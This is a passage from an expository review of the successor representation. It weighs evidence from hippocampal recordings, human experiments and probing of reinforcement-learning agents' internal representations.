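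Deuker and colleagues guarded against such traces by showing people the objects in random order, before and after they learned the route, and measuring how the similarities changed. Bellmund and colleagues repeated their analysis without objects that people had met in direct succession. Excluding adjacent squares would not be enough for the simulated grid, because squares two steps apart share a neighbor and so also become more alike.

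### What a probe's accuracy means

A probe can succeed because the network represents a fact or because the probe computes the fact itself. One check is to train the same kind of probe on the raw observation, as Bush and colleagues did for Sokoban. If it does equally well there, the network may have added nothing. A probe on an untrained network shows how much of the accuracy comes from the network's architecture. Training the probe on shuffled labels shows what accuracy the procedure reaches when the labels are unrelated to the inputs.

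These checks don't solve the problem of the network with a separate unit for each square. Its probe can learn the number of every square, but it could learn any other eight labels just as easily. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this kind of memorization. They assigned each word a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

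A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on a control task with random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The more powerful probe was barely more accurate but much better at memorizing, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Selectivity is limited because high control accuracy can come from the representation rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that the representation may itself contain what the control task requires, such as the identity of each word.

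In the U, the equivalent control would give each square a fixed random number, and the network with separate units would have a selectivity of zero. Another option is to leave squares 3 and 6 out of the probe's training data and test the probe on those squares. The probe could place 3 between 2 and 4 if the representation were ordered by time, but it would have no basis for reading squares 3 and 6 if each had a separate unit.

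A probe may also detect only how long a trip has lasted. Every trip in the U starts in square 1, so a network that only counts steps would appear to represent each square's place in the route. Starting some trips in other squares keeps the step count from always matching the place in the route. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem by shuffling labels only among states at the same position in a sequence. If a probe trained on the real labels does better than one trained on the shuffled labels, position alone cannot explain its success.

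### From readable to used

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if it is readable but plays no causal role in the response. A network might accurately encode the distances between all the squares and still choose every move by a simple rule, such as "turn at the wall".

An intervention tests whether a network uses certain information. The researcher predicts how behavior should change if it does, alters the activations that carry the information, and checks the prediction. The alteration has to be specific to that information. Replacing the activations for square 3 with those for square 6 would probably make the agent turn left instead of right, but so would any change that made it misidentify its location. A better test of temporal structure would disrupt the order of the squares while leaving each one identifiable.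 If the agent uses that order, it should still identify its location but become worse at choosing the nearer of two rewards.

A common way to test whether a network needs some information is to remove the single direction that a probe reads and measure how much performance falls. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that this did not remove the information in a small network that tracked how deeply brackets were nested. The deletion reduced accuracy by nearly a third, yet a newly trained probe read the depth as well as before. Suppose a network stores the same number in two units, and the probe happens to read the first. Deleting that unit will ruin performance if the network also uses the first, but have no effect if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs the number, because the second unit still stores it.

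Jiang repeatedly trained linear probes and deleted the directions they used until no linear probe did better than chance. Deleting that many directions could harm a network regardless of what they encoded, so Jiang also tested deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, deleting the directions found by the probes reduced accuracy by 71% and 89%, while deleting random directions reduced it by less than 3%. The method cannot rule out that a copy of the information remains in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

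Interventions that add or replace activations need similar controls. Kowalyshyn and colleagues compared their change with a random one of the same size and with one computed from shuffled labels. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, also switched off features that had little correlation with the quantity they were studying. Even a change that has the predicted effect can mislead, because it may act through a pathway the network does not normally use, as Jiang notes.

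## Evidence from the hippocampus

Experimenters can rarely change one piece of information in a living hippocampus without changing others. Most tests of the successor representation in brains therefore record activity while an animal or a person passes through a known set of states, and compare it with the theory's predictions. The first evidence came from other laboratories' previously published experiments, which Stachenfeld and colleagues simulated in 2017.

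### Place fields on tracks, near barriers and near rewards

The area in which a place cell fires is its place field. In 2000 Mehta and colleagues reported that initially symmetric place fields became skewed backward as rats ran repeatedly in one direction along a narrow track. A successor representation predicts this skew. In simulations by Stachenfeld and colleagues, fields were symmetric when the animal was equally likely to move either way and skewed when 90% of its moves went right. A map of straight-line distances or shortest paths would not predict the change from symmetric to skewed fields.

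Barriers provide weaker evidence. Alvernhe and colleagues (2011) blocked the shortest route to food in a maze modeled on one of Tolman's. Place fields near the barrier changed shape, while fields farther away stayed much the same. The simulated fields showed the same pattern, because discounting limits how far the effects of a blocked passage spread through the table. But a barrier also adds a wall and changes how the rats move, and either could alter place fields without any prediction of future states.

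Hollup and colleagues had rats swim around a ring-shaped pool to a hidden platform where they could rest. The segment with the platform contained the most place fields, and the segment before it the second most. A successor representation gives the same ranking for an animal that lingers at the platform and always swims the same way. But it also predicts larger fields near the platform, and Hollup and colleagues found fields of roughly equal size everywhere. Stachenfeld and colleagues acknowledged that this mismatch leaves their account of reward incomplete.

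Clustering alone is weak evidence for a successor representation because it may have another source. In the model in *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki, 2026), some input neurons are active just before or just after a reward. These inputs shift place fields toward the reward before a second layer learns a predictive map from the unevenly spaced fields.

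The theory also covers grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points across an enclosure. Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that these cells correspond to eigenvectors of M, the kind of pattern that separated the two triangles. If so, walls should distort the grid. Krupic and colleagues (2015) had found that grid patterns in the two halves of a trapezoid were less alike than those in the two halves of a square, and the eigenvectors showed the same difference. In a maze of parallel arms joined at alternate ends, both the recorded grids and the eigenvectors tended to repeat in every other arm.

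Carpenter and colleagues (2015) recorded grid cells in two connected rooms. At first the cells repeated the same pattern in each room, but over several days they formed a single pattern spanning both. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that grid cells were settling into a uniform measure of distance. Stachenfeld and colleagues reproduced the change with eigenvectors that also depended on the wall between the rooms. But many of their eigenvectors looked nothing like a regular grid, so under the theory those must correspond to other, less regular cells in the same region.

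### Sequences of pictures and dots

Stachenfeld and colleagues were explaining results they already knew. Experiments with sequences of pictures test their account further and rule out walls and running speed as alternative explanations.

*Neural representations of events arise from temporal community structure* (Schapiro, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) used 15 abstract images, which formed three groups of five on a hidden graph. People watched a random walk over the graph, in which each image had four equally likely successors. The walk tended to stay in one group for a long time before crossing to another through one of a few linking images (*Facilitating open-science with realistic fMRI simulation*).

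People came to treat the crossings as breaks between events, and their brain activity grouped the images in the same way. Every permitted step was equally likely, so differences in the probability of the next image cannot explain this. A follow-up by the same laboratory found the grouping in the hippocampus, most strongly toward the front, using a statistical threshold not corrected for the number of locations tested.

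However, the grouping does not require a long horizon. The rows of a one-step table would form the same groups as the rows of M, because two images in the interior of a group share three of their four possible successors, while the two images on either side of a crossing share none.

In *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017) used a different signal. A brain region usually responds less to an item right after responding to a similar one. They used the size of this reduction for pairs of objects to reconstruct a map of the hidden graph that had determined the order of the objects. Stachenfeld and colleagues report that a successor measure explained the hippocampal signal best.

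In the virtual city with teleporters, Deuker and colleagues found that hippocampal patterns became more alike for objects close together in either space or time. Each effect remained after they controlled for the other. Stachenfeld and colleagues reproduced both effects in simulation, but a mixture of a spatial map and a temporal one could also produce them.

Brain scans average over very large numbers of neurons. Tacikowski, Kalender and colleagues (2024), in *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience*, recorded single neurons in 17 people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. Each person saw six pictures of people, arranged on this graph:

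```
        1
       / \
      2---3
     / \ / \
    4---5---6
```

The pictures appeared first in a mixed order, then in six blocks that followed a random walk over the links, and finally in a mixed order again. The patients did unrelated tasks, such as judging whether a picture showed a man or a woman, and none reported noticing a graph. Among 546 neurons in the hippocampus and the neighboring entorhinal cortex, 97 gradually came to respond more to pictures linked to the one they had originally preferred. On average, these neurons still responded more to those pictures after the walk ended.

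Picture 1 is two steps from 4, 5 and 6, so a map of shortest paths would place all three equally far from it. In the neurons' responses, 5 was closer to 1 than 4 or 6 were, but it is also closer in a straight line on the drawing. Tacikowski and colleagues therefore compared all the neural distances with three templates: successor, shortest-path and straight-line. The successor template fit best in every stage of the walk. After the walk, its advantage over the straight-line template was no longer statistically significant.

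The successor template put the inner pictures, 2, 3 and 5, especially close together. M does the same if closeness is measured by its entries, but not if it is measured by the distance between its rows. For a random walk with γ at 0.9, the entry linking two inner pictures is 2.00, while the entries linking a corner and an adjacent inner picture average 1.65 over the two directions. But the rows for two inner pictures are 1.29 apart, farther than the 1.18 between the rows for a corner and an adjacent inner picture. The experiment measured distances between population responses, which the theory identifies with rows. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the neurons reflected the order of the pictures, but weaker evidence that they had the exact geometry of a successor representation.

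Ekman, Kusch and colleagues (2023), in *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex*, tested the direction of the prediction. They showed 35 people four dots in a fixed order, A-B-C-D, within half a second. After more than 500 repetitions, some trials showed only one of the dots. Each part of the primary visual cortex responds to a different part of the visual field, so brain scans could show whether the parts that respond to the missing dots' positions were active.

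When B appeared alone, activity rose at the positions of C and D but not at that of A. A successor representation fit activity in the visual cortex better than a model in which any dot reactivates all the others equally. The fitted γ was 0.14, so the prediction covered only the near future, with predicted activity falling to 14% one dot ahead and about 2% two dots ahead.

Signals from the hippocampus were weaker. A classifier trained on them to identify which of eight positions a dot occupied was right 15% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance, though the difference was statistically reliable. On the single-dot trials, hippocampal activity also favored later dots over earlier ones. In a separate scan at the end, however, the activity faded with distance in the sequence in both directions, past and future, and a two-way model fit better than a successor representation. Ekman and colleagues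 note that their design cannot distinguish a stored successor representation from a one-step model that the brain runs forward when needed.

### Choices after a change

We can make that distinction from behavior if the task changes at the right point. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, compared how people adapt to changed rewards and to changed sequences. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task of this kind. People first learn two sequences of three pictures, 1-3-5 with a reward of 10 and 2-4-6 with a reward of 1.

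People then see only the later parts of the sequences, starting from 3 and 4. In one condition, the two rewards trade places. In the other, the last two pictures trade places, so 3 leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5, but each picture keeps its reward. Finally, people choose whether to start in 1 or 2. In both conditions, the better choice has changed from 1 to 2.

A stored successor representation lets a person adapt to changed rewards but not to changed sequences, just as it handled the moved reward but not the new barrier in the simulations by Russek and colleagues. An updated one-step model handles both changes. Someone who had stored only a value for each picture would adapt to neither. In two behavioral studies, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed sequences, as the successor representation predicts.

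These studies measured only choices. Russek and colleagues later used brain scans to look for the corresponding error in neural activity. While people weighed their options, activity in sensory cortex reflected the states they expected. When people made the mistaken choices that a successor representation predicts, this activity reflected the same kind of mistaken expectations. The result connects the theory to decisions, but it does not show that the hippocampus stores the successor representation.

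The same formula can describe behavior without any claim about the brain. *Experience-dependent emergence of multi-scale spatial organization during foraging in freely moving marmosets* used a successor representation with γ at 0.7 to summarize which food dispensers the monkeys would visit over their next several moves. A good fit shows that an observer can predict the monkeys' movements, but it doesn't show what their neurons represent.

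### Four boxes with lockable doors

A direct neural test would change which states follow which while keeping the walls in place, and would record place cells throughout. *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity* (Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test with five rats.

The rats moved among four identical boxes, each 60 centimeters square, arranged in a larger square. Swinging doors joined neighboring boxes. An experimenter could lock a door in one or both directions with a small piece of metal at the top, and a locked door looked and felt like an unlocked one until a rat pushed it. On each trial, a bell rang at one box and the experimenter threw cereal into it. The rat went there and foraged for at least half a minute before the next bell.

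Each day's recording had five sessions, each with 12 trials and lasting 23 minutes on average. All doors were open in the first two sessions and the last. In the third and fourth, either one door was locked both ways or all four doors opened in one direction only. Duvelle and colleagues recorded place cells in dorsal CA1, the upper part of one of the hippocampus's main subregions. They recorded 261 cells on days with a fully locked door and 161 on days with one-way doors.

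The rats learned the changes quickly. Within the first quarter of the first changed session, they pushed locked doors less often than open ones. When every door opened again in the last session, they still tended to avoid those that had been locked. They did not always choose the best route to the bell, perhaps because they lost little by foraging along the way.

The place cells did not respond to the change. If they had encoded the connections, their firing maps should have differed more between an open session and a locked one than between two open sessions. The maps showed no such difference within 25 centimeters of the doors. The fields also kept their size, firing rate and position. Of the 56 cells with a field near a fully locked door, only three changed in a pattern that fit the locking. Across all cells, such changes were no more common than changes between the two open sessions.

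Duvelle and colleagues also trained a decoder on a session with every door open to infer the rat's location from its place cells. The decoder did not become significantly less accurate when a door was locked. Even with every door open, most place fields near a door stopped at the door.

### Can the theory accommodate the result?

Duvelle and colleagues used only periods of foraging for most of their comparisons, because locked doors change a rat's speed and direction as it travels between boxes, and both affect place cells. A defender of the theory might object that locking a door may barely have changed a foraging rat's expected future. A foraging rat usually stays where it is, and the experimenter deliberately scattered food in front of doors, so a rat beside a door was often not about to go through it. This objection applies to only part of the evidence, because the decoder and the analysis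 of fields that crossed doorways also included travel between boxes.

The horizon matters for the same reason. Suppose a rat leaves its box about once a minute, at a random moment. If its map has an average horizon of one second, 1/(1 + 60), or 1.6%, of a typical row falls after the rat leaves. With a 20-second horizon, the share is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. The effect of locking a door could be almost undetectable with the first horizon but should be noticeable with the second. A very short horizon therefore makes the theory harder to refute in most of the box, though less so beside the doors, where crossings begin. It also makes the map much less useful for choosing a route through several boxes.

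Horizons may be longer toward the other end of the hippocampus, where place fields are larger. Stachenfeld and colleagues suggested that γ increases in that direction. The subiculum, which receives input from CA1, may also have longer horizons. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* simulated successor features computed from CA1 place cells. The simulated fields stretched along walls and into corners, like those of real subicular neurons. If the subiculum computes the successor representation, CA1 could supply a stable set of locations unaffected by locks.

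Nobody recorded those regions in the four boxes, so this possibility remains open. But anyone who uses it to discount the finding that locked doors left CA1 unchanged would also have to give less weight to the barrier result that Stachenfeld and colleagues used to support the theory, because that result came from CA1 too.

Slow learning is another possible explanation. The experimenters usually changed the door arrangement from day to day, and a map that averaged over many days would hardly change during two sessions with locked doors. However, Duvelle and colleagues point out that the theory reproduces the earlier barrier effect, which appeared over a similar period. The rats also avoided locked doors within minutes, so if the CA1 map was still out of date, they must have relied on information stored in some other form.

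Duvelle and colleagues suggest that the theory may work best when behavior is repetitive. On a narrow track, a rat takes the same path hundreds of times, so its current location predicts its next ones well. In the four boxes, the bells sent it to changing destinations. That could explain why the expected skew appeared on the track but not in the boxes. If they are right, the theory applies much more narrowly than intended, since it was also meant to explain flexible navigation.

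### Boundaries and hidden states

In the boundary vector cell model, an older account of place fields, each place cell receives input from neurons that respond to a boundary, such as a wall, at a certain distance and direction. Adding a barrier changes that input and therefore nearby place fields, which fits the maze recordings. Locking an existing door doesn't move any walls, so the input and the place fields should stay the same, which fits the recordings from the four boxes.

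Other results from the boxes are harder to explain with the same model. Because the boxes had identical walls, a cell driven only by boundaries should fire at the same spot in each. In earlier experiments with identical compartments, most place cells did so, and the median correlation between a cell's maps in different compartments was above 0.5. Duvelle and colleagues found a median of only 0.10. A variant of the model that uses different boundary inputs in different contexts could explain the low correlation. But boundaries alone do not explain why fields on a track become skewed as a rat repeats the same run.

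A second rival account starts from the problem of recognizing states. Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, followed thousands of CA1 neurons in each of 11 mice over days or weeks. The mice ran along two virtual corridors that looked the same except for a pattern on the walls near the start. The pattern indicated whether water would be available at the nearer or farther of two reward zones.

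At first, neurons responded alike in stretches of corridor that looked alike. With training, these responses became nearly uncorrelated. Responses to different gray stretches within the same corridor diverged first. In most mice, responses to the matching stretches before the far reward zone in the two corridors diverged next, followed by responses to the matching stretches before the near zone. Responses at the starts of the two corridors remained similar, as expected, because a mouse there could not yet know which trial it was on.

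A successor representation defined over what the mouse sees would not produce this separation. The views that follow are nearly the same in both corridors, so twin stretches would have nearly identical rows. One could instead treat "gray wall after the near pattern" and "gray wall after the far pattern" as separate states, just as the maze agent's trips to C and D could have separate versions of J. The rows would then differ, but the theory would not explain how the hippocampus learned to tell the two states apart.

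Sun and colleagues compared the recordings with several models. The best-matching model gives each view many possible hidden states and learns the probability of moving from one state to another. It was the only model that reproduced the order in which the stretches separated. An animal could in principle compute a successor representation from this table of one-step transition probabilities. The two accounts could therefore describe successive stages, with one process identifying the states and another predicting which will follow.

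The comparison also included transformers, the type of artificial network behind most language models. They predicted the next view accurately but kept similar activations for look-alike stretches unless their training explicitly rewarded separating them. Accurate prediction alone therefore does not guarantee that a network will organize its states as the mouse hippocampus does.

### How synapses could learn the map

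The brain is unlikely to use a successor representation unless neurons can learn one. Many synapses follow spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a connection strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one. The two neurons must usually fire within tens of milliseconds of each other, but an animal may take seconds to move from one place field to the next.

Three models published in 2023 addressed this problem. George and colleagues used the hippocampus's theta rhythm. Within each cycle, place cells along the animal's path fire in rapid succession, which compresses the sequence of places into the time window that synapses need. Bono and colleagues applied a spike-timing rule to connections that run forward from one layer to the next, and their network learned both while the animal moved and while it replayed earlier paths at rest. Fang and colleagues used recurrent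 connections, which feed a layer's activity back into itself.

Keck, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations*, show how the recurrent version performs the calculation. Let φ be the input that identifies the current state, W the connection strengths and p the activity of the neurons. The activity settles where

p = γWp + (1 − γ)φ, which gives p = (1 − γ)(I − γW)⁻¹φ.

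Suppose learning has made the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* equal to the probability that state *i* follows state *j*, and let γ be the strength of the network's feedback. The activity then settles to the current state's row of M, multiplied by 1 − γ. The network has learned only single steps, and the feedback adds up the longer paths. Changing γ would therefore lengthen or shorten the horizon without new learning.

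The result depends on whether the learning rule respects the order of events. Keck and colleagues combined a part that strengthens connections from earlier states to later ones, with weight α, and a part that does the reverse, with weight β. After training, the network computes a successor representation for the transition matrix

P* = [α/(α + β)]P_forward + [β/(α + β)]P_backward.

P_forward contains the probabilities of the next state, and P_backward contains the probabilities of the previous one. If β is zero, the network learns the ordinary successor representation. If α and β are equal, it learns the successor representation for an agent that is equally likely to move forward or backward in time, whatever direction the real agent took.

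If an agent always runs clockwise around a loop of 100 squares and γ is 0.9, its true successor representation has an entry of 0.81 for the square two steps ahead and almost zero for the square two steps behind. Under the symmetric rule, both entries are about 0.90. An observer could still tell from this map which squares are close in time, but not which way the agent runs.

Both kinds of rule may operate in the hippocampus. Under some experimental conditions, recurrent synapses in CA3, the subregion that feeds CA1, strengthen whenever two neurons fire close together, in either order. With repeated running, fields shifted less in the model's CA3 layer than in its CA1 layer, as in animal recordings. Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki cite evidence that backward skew is prominent in CA1 and largely absent in CA3. The two-way fading that Ekman and colleagues observed resembles a symmetric map, but they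 analyzed the hippocampus as a whole and could not attribute the fading to CA3.

A symmetric map can also be useful. In simulations by Keck and colleagues, agents with a symmetric map were better at reaching new goals without relearning it, as long as they could travel between places in both directions. When some moves were possible in only one direction, agents with the ordinary successor representation did better.

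### What the record supports

The strongest evidence is for sensitivity to temporal order. Rats' place fields become skewed along a repeated route, and people's neurons come to respond similarly to pictures that follow one another, even when the pictures have no location. The evidence that the hippocampus stores M itself is weaker. The recordings that fit the theory best mostly come from stable sequences, where a stored M and a one-step model run forward can predict the same activity. Momennejad and colleagues changed the sequence and found the expected errors, but only in choices. Duvelle and colleagues changed the connections between locations while recording place cells and found no response.

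An experiment that combined these designs could better distinguish the accounts. Rats would run a fixed loop until their place fields became skewed, and the experimenters would then change how often the rats took each branch, without changing any walls or doors. A boundary account predicts no change in the fields. If the hippocampus stores a successor representation, fields near the branch should shift first, whereas if it updates a one-step model, more distant fields should shift just as soon.

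## Temporal structure that arises in reinforcement-learning agents

Artificial networks are easier to test than brains because researchers can record every activation and control what the agent experiences. Agents that learn only to collect reward are especially informative because their training doesn't specify which states are close in time, so any temporal structure in their networks must be a by-product of learning to get reward. There are mathematical reasons to expect this structure, but they depend on conditions that ordinary training often fails to meet.

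### How value learning could produce temporal structure

Many agents learn values by temporal differences, using the update rule for M with rewards in place of visits, so each state's estimate follows those of its successors. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, worked out what happens to the estimates before they become accurate. If all the estimates change at the same steady rate, then

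Vₜ − V = e^(−t(I − γP))(V₀ − V).

Here V₀ contains the initial estimates, Vₜ the estimates after training for time t, and V the true values. The error shrinks separately along each eigenvector of P. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the error falls to e^(−(1 − γλ)t) of its original size, so errors in slowly changing patterns, with λ close to 1, last longest.

In the two linked triangles with γ = 0.9, 61% of the constant part of the error remains after five units of training time, along with 24% of the pattern that separates the triangles and only 0.3% of the next pattern. The remaining error is therefore similar for states in the same triangle but differs between triangles. This happens even if there is no reward.

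In Monte Carlo learning, the agent waits until the end of a trip and learns from the total reward it received. It reaches the same values without this effect. Every part of the error shrinks at the same rate, and after five units of time 0.7% of each part remains. The temporal structure therefore comes from learning one estimate from another, and it could not be detected from the final values alone.

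The error eventually disappears under either method, so any lasting structure has to be in the network's features, the activations φ(s) from which it computes V(s) = w·φ(s). Training changes both the features and the weights w. If rewards are rare, the network can predict values near zero by making w very small. The features then almost stop changing, because each update to them is proportional to w.

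Lyle and Rowland obtained a clearer result by giving the network a very large number of value predictions, all computed from the same features with fixed random weights. With no reward and equal updates to every state, the features shrink toward zero and come to span the leading eigenvectors of P, which distinguish large regions.

Fixing the weights affects which features the agent learns. When Lyle and Rowland let the weights change in a four-room environment, one feature at first resembled a smooth eigenvector. Later it settled on the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, which varies sharply between neighboring squares. Temporal structure can therefore appear early in training and later disappear.

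### What a single reward leaves out

Tang and Munos (2023) use a simple example in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* to show why predicting one reward may not be enough for a network to learn temporal structure. A network with a single feature can make that feature equal to the state's value and set its weight, w, to 1. It then predicts value perfectly but has learned nothing else about which states follow which. A larger network can represent more information, but training it to predict one reward does little to make it learn more.

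Predicting many rewards changes this. Suppose each of the network's predictions concerns a different, randomly chosen reward. With fixed weights, Lyle and Rowland showed that the features converge to

Φ = MZ,

where Φ has one row of features per state, M is the successor representation and Z is a table of random numbers. The difference between two states' features is then the difference between their rows in M, multiplied by Z. If the numbers in Z are independent and have the same variance, the expected squared distance between two states' features is proportional to the squared distance between their rows. This is exactly the geometry that the theory of the hippocampus predicts.

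Networks can learn much of the main structure of M by predicting as few as eight random rewards. Tang and Munos simulated 100 random environments with 30 states each and trained networks with two features to predict one, two, four or eight random rewards. They scored how much of the main structure the features captured, on a scale where 1 is the maximum for a symmetric P. The median score rose with the number of rewards and passed 0.8 with eight.

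The proof that the score cannot fall assumes that P is symmetric (a step from one state to another is as likely as the reverse), that the rewards together treat all states alike, and that the weights fully adapt before the features change. In the simulations with random environments, P was not symmetric, and the score still tended to rise, though not steadily.

In the extreme case, the network predicts a separate reward for each state, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The values it has to learn are then the entries of M. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this case for networks with fewer features than states. Its results suggest that temporal-difference learning moves the features toward the leading eigenvectors of P, while Monte Carlo learning finds the principal components of M. The two sets of features coincide when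 P is symmetric.

Transitions are far from symmetric when an agent always moves in the same direction around a loop of three states. No pair of features can settle on the leading patterns, because the only patterns that distinguish the states move around the loop with the agent. Le Lan and colleagues found that two features trained by temporal differences kept rotating and never converged. The theory works best for agents that wander aimlessly, but training for reward usually eliminates this behavior, and an agent that has learned to reach a goal tends to move in one direction.

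### Predicting the next representation

Some agents also train their networks to predict their own next activations. If F is the matrix that makes the prediction, training reduces

‖Fφ(s) − φ(s′)‖²

over the steps the agent takes. No reward is involved, and there is an obvious way to cheat: giving every state the same features makes the error zero.

*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) identified two conditions that together prevent this collapse. The predictor F must always be the best one for the current features, and each update must treat the target φ(s′) as fixed, so that training cannot reduce the error by moving the target toward the prediction. The features then keep their lengths and the angles between them throughout training, so features that start out different cannot become the same. In simulations, removing either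 condition made two initially unrelated features drift together.

Training never lowers a certain score if P is also symmetric, the training data cover all states equally, and the features start out at right angles to each other. This score is highest when the features are the eigenvectors of P with the largest absolute eigenvalues. Tang and colleagues could not guarantee that training reaches this maximum, and in a two-state example it sometimes stopped at a vector that was not an eigenvector.

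Scoring features by their absolute eigenvalues means that a feature that flips sign at every step can score as high as one that stays constant. Suppose an agent moves left or right at random on a ring of eight squares. Every step takes it from an odd square to an even one or back, so a feature equal to 1 on odd squares and −1 on even ones is perfectly predictable, with an eigenvalue of −1. The only other pattern with an absolute eigenvalue of 1 is the constant one, which, as *R2R2* (2026) points out, exists in every such system and does not distinguish any states. The highest-scoring pair of features would therefore represent neighboring squares differently and squares two steps apart identically.

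A successor representation with γ = 0.9 gives the odd–even pattern a weight of 0.53, the lowest of any pattern, while the smoothest patterns that vary around the ring get 2.75. Self-prediction favors predictable patterns, which are often slow but can also alternate rapidly. If the agent sometimes stayed in place, the alternation would be less predictable and self-prediction would favor it less.

### Clusters and scores in trained agents

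Early evidence from real networks came from Atari games. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) studied deep Q-networks, which learn the value of each available action from the screen. They recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer in 120,000 game states and mapped them with t-SNE, which tends to place similar points near each other. The states formed clusters, and the agent entered and left some of them at consistent points. Zahavy and colleagues interpreted these clusters as options and concluded that the networks had discovered temporal abstractions without being trained to find them.

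The maps are suggestive, but consecutive screens in a video game look alike anyway. The automatic version of the analysis also assigned each state to a cluster partly according to the states just before and after it, so some of the temporal coherence came from the method. A related paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (2016), clustered states by their t-SNE coordinates and the network's value estimate, which makes states with similar values more likely to share a cluster.

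Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced visual inspection with a score they called dynamics awareness:

1 − (average distance from a state to its successor) / (average distance from a state to a random state).

The score is zero if successors are no closer than random states, and 0.75 if they are a quarter as far away. It measures only single steps, so a one-step table could produce a high score as easily as a successor representation could.

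In the main experiment, agents received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in a maze with 173 open squares on a 15-by-15 grid. Wang and colleagues trained 30 types of DQN agent five times each. They then froze the 150 resulting representations and tested how well new agents could use them to learn each of 173 goals. Dynamics awareness rose substantially during the original training, and the representations that transferred best had medium to high scores.

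Visual similarity is a less likely explanation here than in Atari games. The images differed only in the agent's location, so images of neighboring squares shared no more pixels than images of distant ones. But the networks' early layers combine adjacent pixels, which could give nearby locations similar representations even without any learning about time. Moves into a wall leave the agent in place, and the resulting zero distances raise any network's score. Most of the agents also had an extra training task, such as predicting the next representation or successor features, so reward was not the only possible cause of the rise.

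The Atari results better show what reward does without such tasks. Wang and colleagues trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on three games and compared its dynamics awareness with that of untrained networks. Dynamics awareness rose in Freeway but fell considerably in Space Invaders and Breakout. The untrained networks for those two games already scored fairly high, so someone who measured only the trained agents could have credited learning with structure that it had reduced.

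Wang and colleagues could offer only a speculative explanation for the difference. In the maze and in Freeway, where a player crosses a road, the agent's actions do not affect the walls or traffic. In Space Invaders and Breakout, a successful agent gradually destroys the objects on the screen, and a good representation may stay similar across much of a well-played game.

### Adding a predictive objective

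Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, tested the effect of prediction more directly by training otherwise similar networks with and without it. Their agents searched for a hidden reward in an open arena of 64 squares. The first version learned only values. The second also had to keep the representations of randomly chosen states apart, and the third had to do all of this and predict its next representation.

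The value-only network devoted more of its representational space to states near the reward. The network trained to keep states apart spread them out evenly, regardless of the arena's layout. Only the predictive network reproduced the overall structure of the arena, and it learned the task in the fewest training steps. But in an open arena, that structure could reflect either space or time.

A second experiment separated the effect of temporal order from that of visual similarity by changing the order of states without changing their appearance. For each of ten units in the part of the network that processes images, Fang and Stachenfeld chose a group of locations that activated the unit strongly and a group that did not. They then trained the network on sequences that jumped from one group to the other. Around the jump, the unit's response to its preferred locations fell and its response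 to the others rose. The value-only network did not show this pattern. Visual similarity cannot explain the change because the images stayed the same. This is some of the clearest evidence that a network can learn to represent states alike because one follows the other.

Fang and Stachenfeld trained networks with predictive discount factors of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. The networks that predicted further ahead separated the arena's corners more clearly and adapted faster when the reward moved. But when the experimenters kept the reward in place and scrambled the connections between squares, what the predictive networks had learned about which states follow which became a handicap, and they adapted more slowly than networks trained only to keep states apart.

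The prediction module also developed units resembling place cells, far more often than networks without the predictive objective did. On a circular track, the units' fields shifted slightly backward, as in rats. This similarity is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the module was trained to predict a future state, so a unit that responds to a location should start responding before the agent gets there.

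### States with the same value or the same best action

Reward training can also produce similar representations for states that are far apart in time. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared DQN with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and learns values mainly to make those adjustments less noisy. Both used the same network design, except for the outputs, to solve a branching maze in which reaching the goal takes six left-or-right choices.

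The researchers looked at two ways in which states could be equivalent. Two states are symmetric if their actions can be paired so that matching actions bring the same reward and lead to states that are also symmetric. Two dead ends at the same depth of a wrong branch are an example. Two states can also be equivalent because they have the same best action, such as moving left, even if they are in different parts of the maze.

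DQN represented symmetric states alike, but not states that merely had the same best action. PPO did the opposite, although both agents solved the maze. Of all pairs of states, 2.4% were symmetric and 30% had the same best action. Only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were also symmetric.

DQN and PPO differ in their training data as well as their objectives. DQN learns from stored experience, including moves made under older policies, while PPO learns from its current behavior. Halvagal and colleagues therefore trained a third agent, Deep SARSA, which learns values like DQN but from its current behavior like PPO. In a smaller version of the maze, its representation resembled DQN's, which suggests that the objective is the main cause of the difference between DQN's and PPO's representations.

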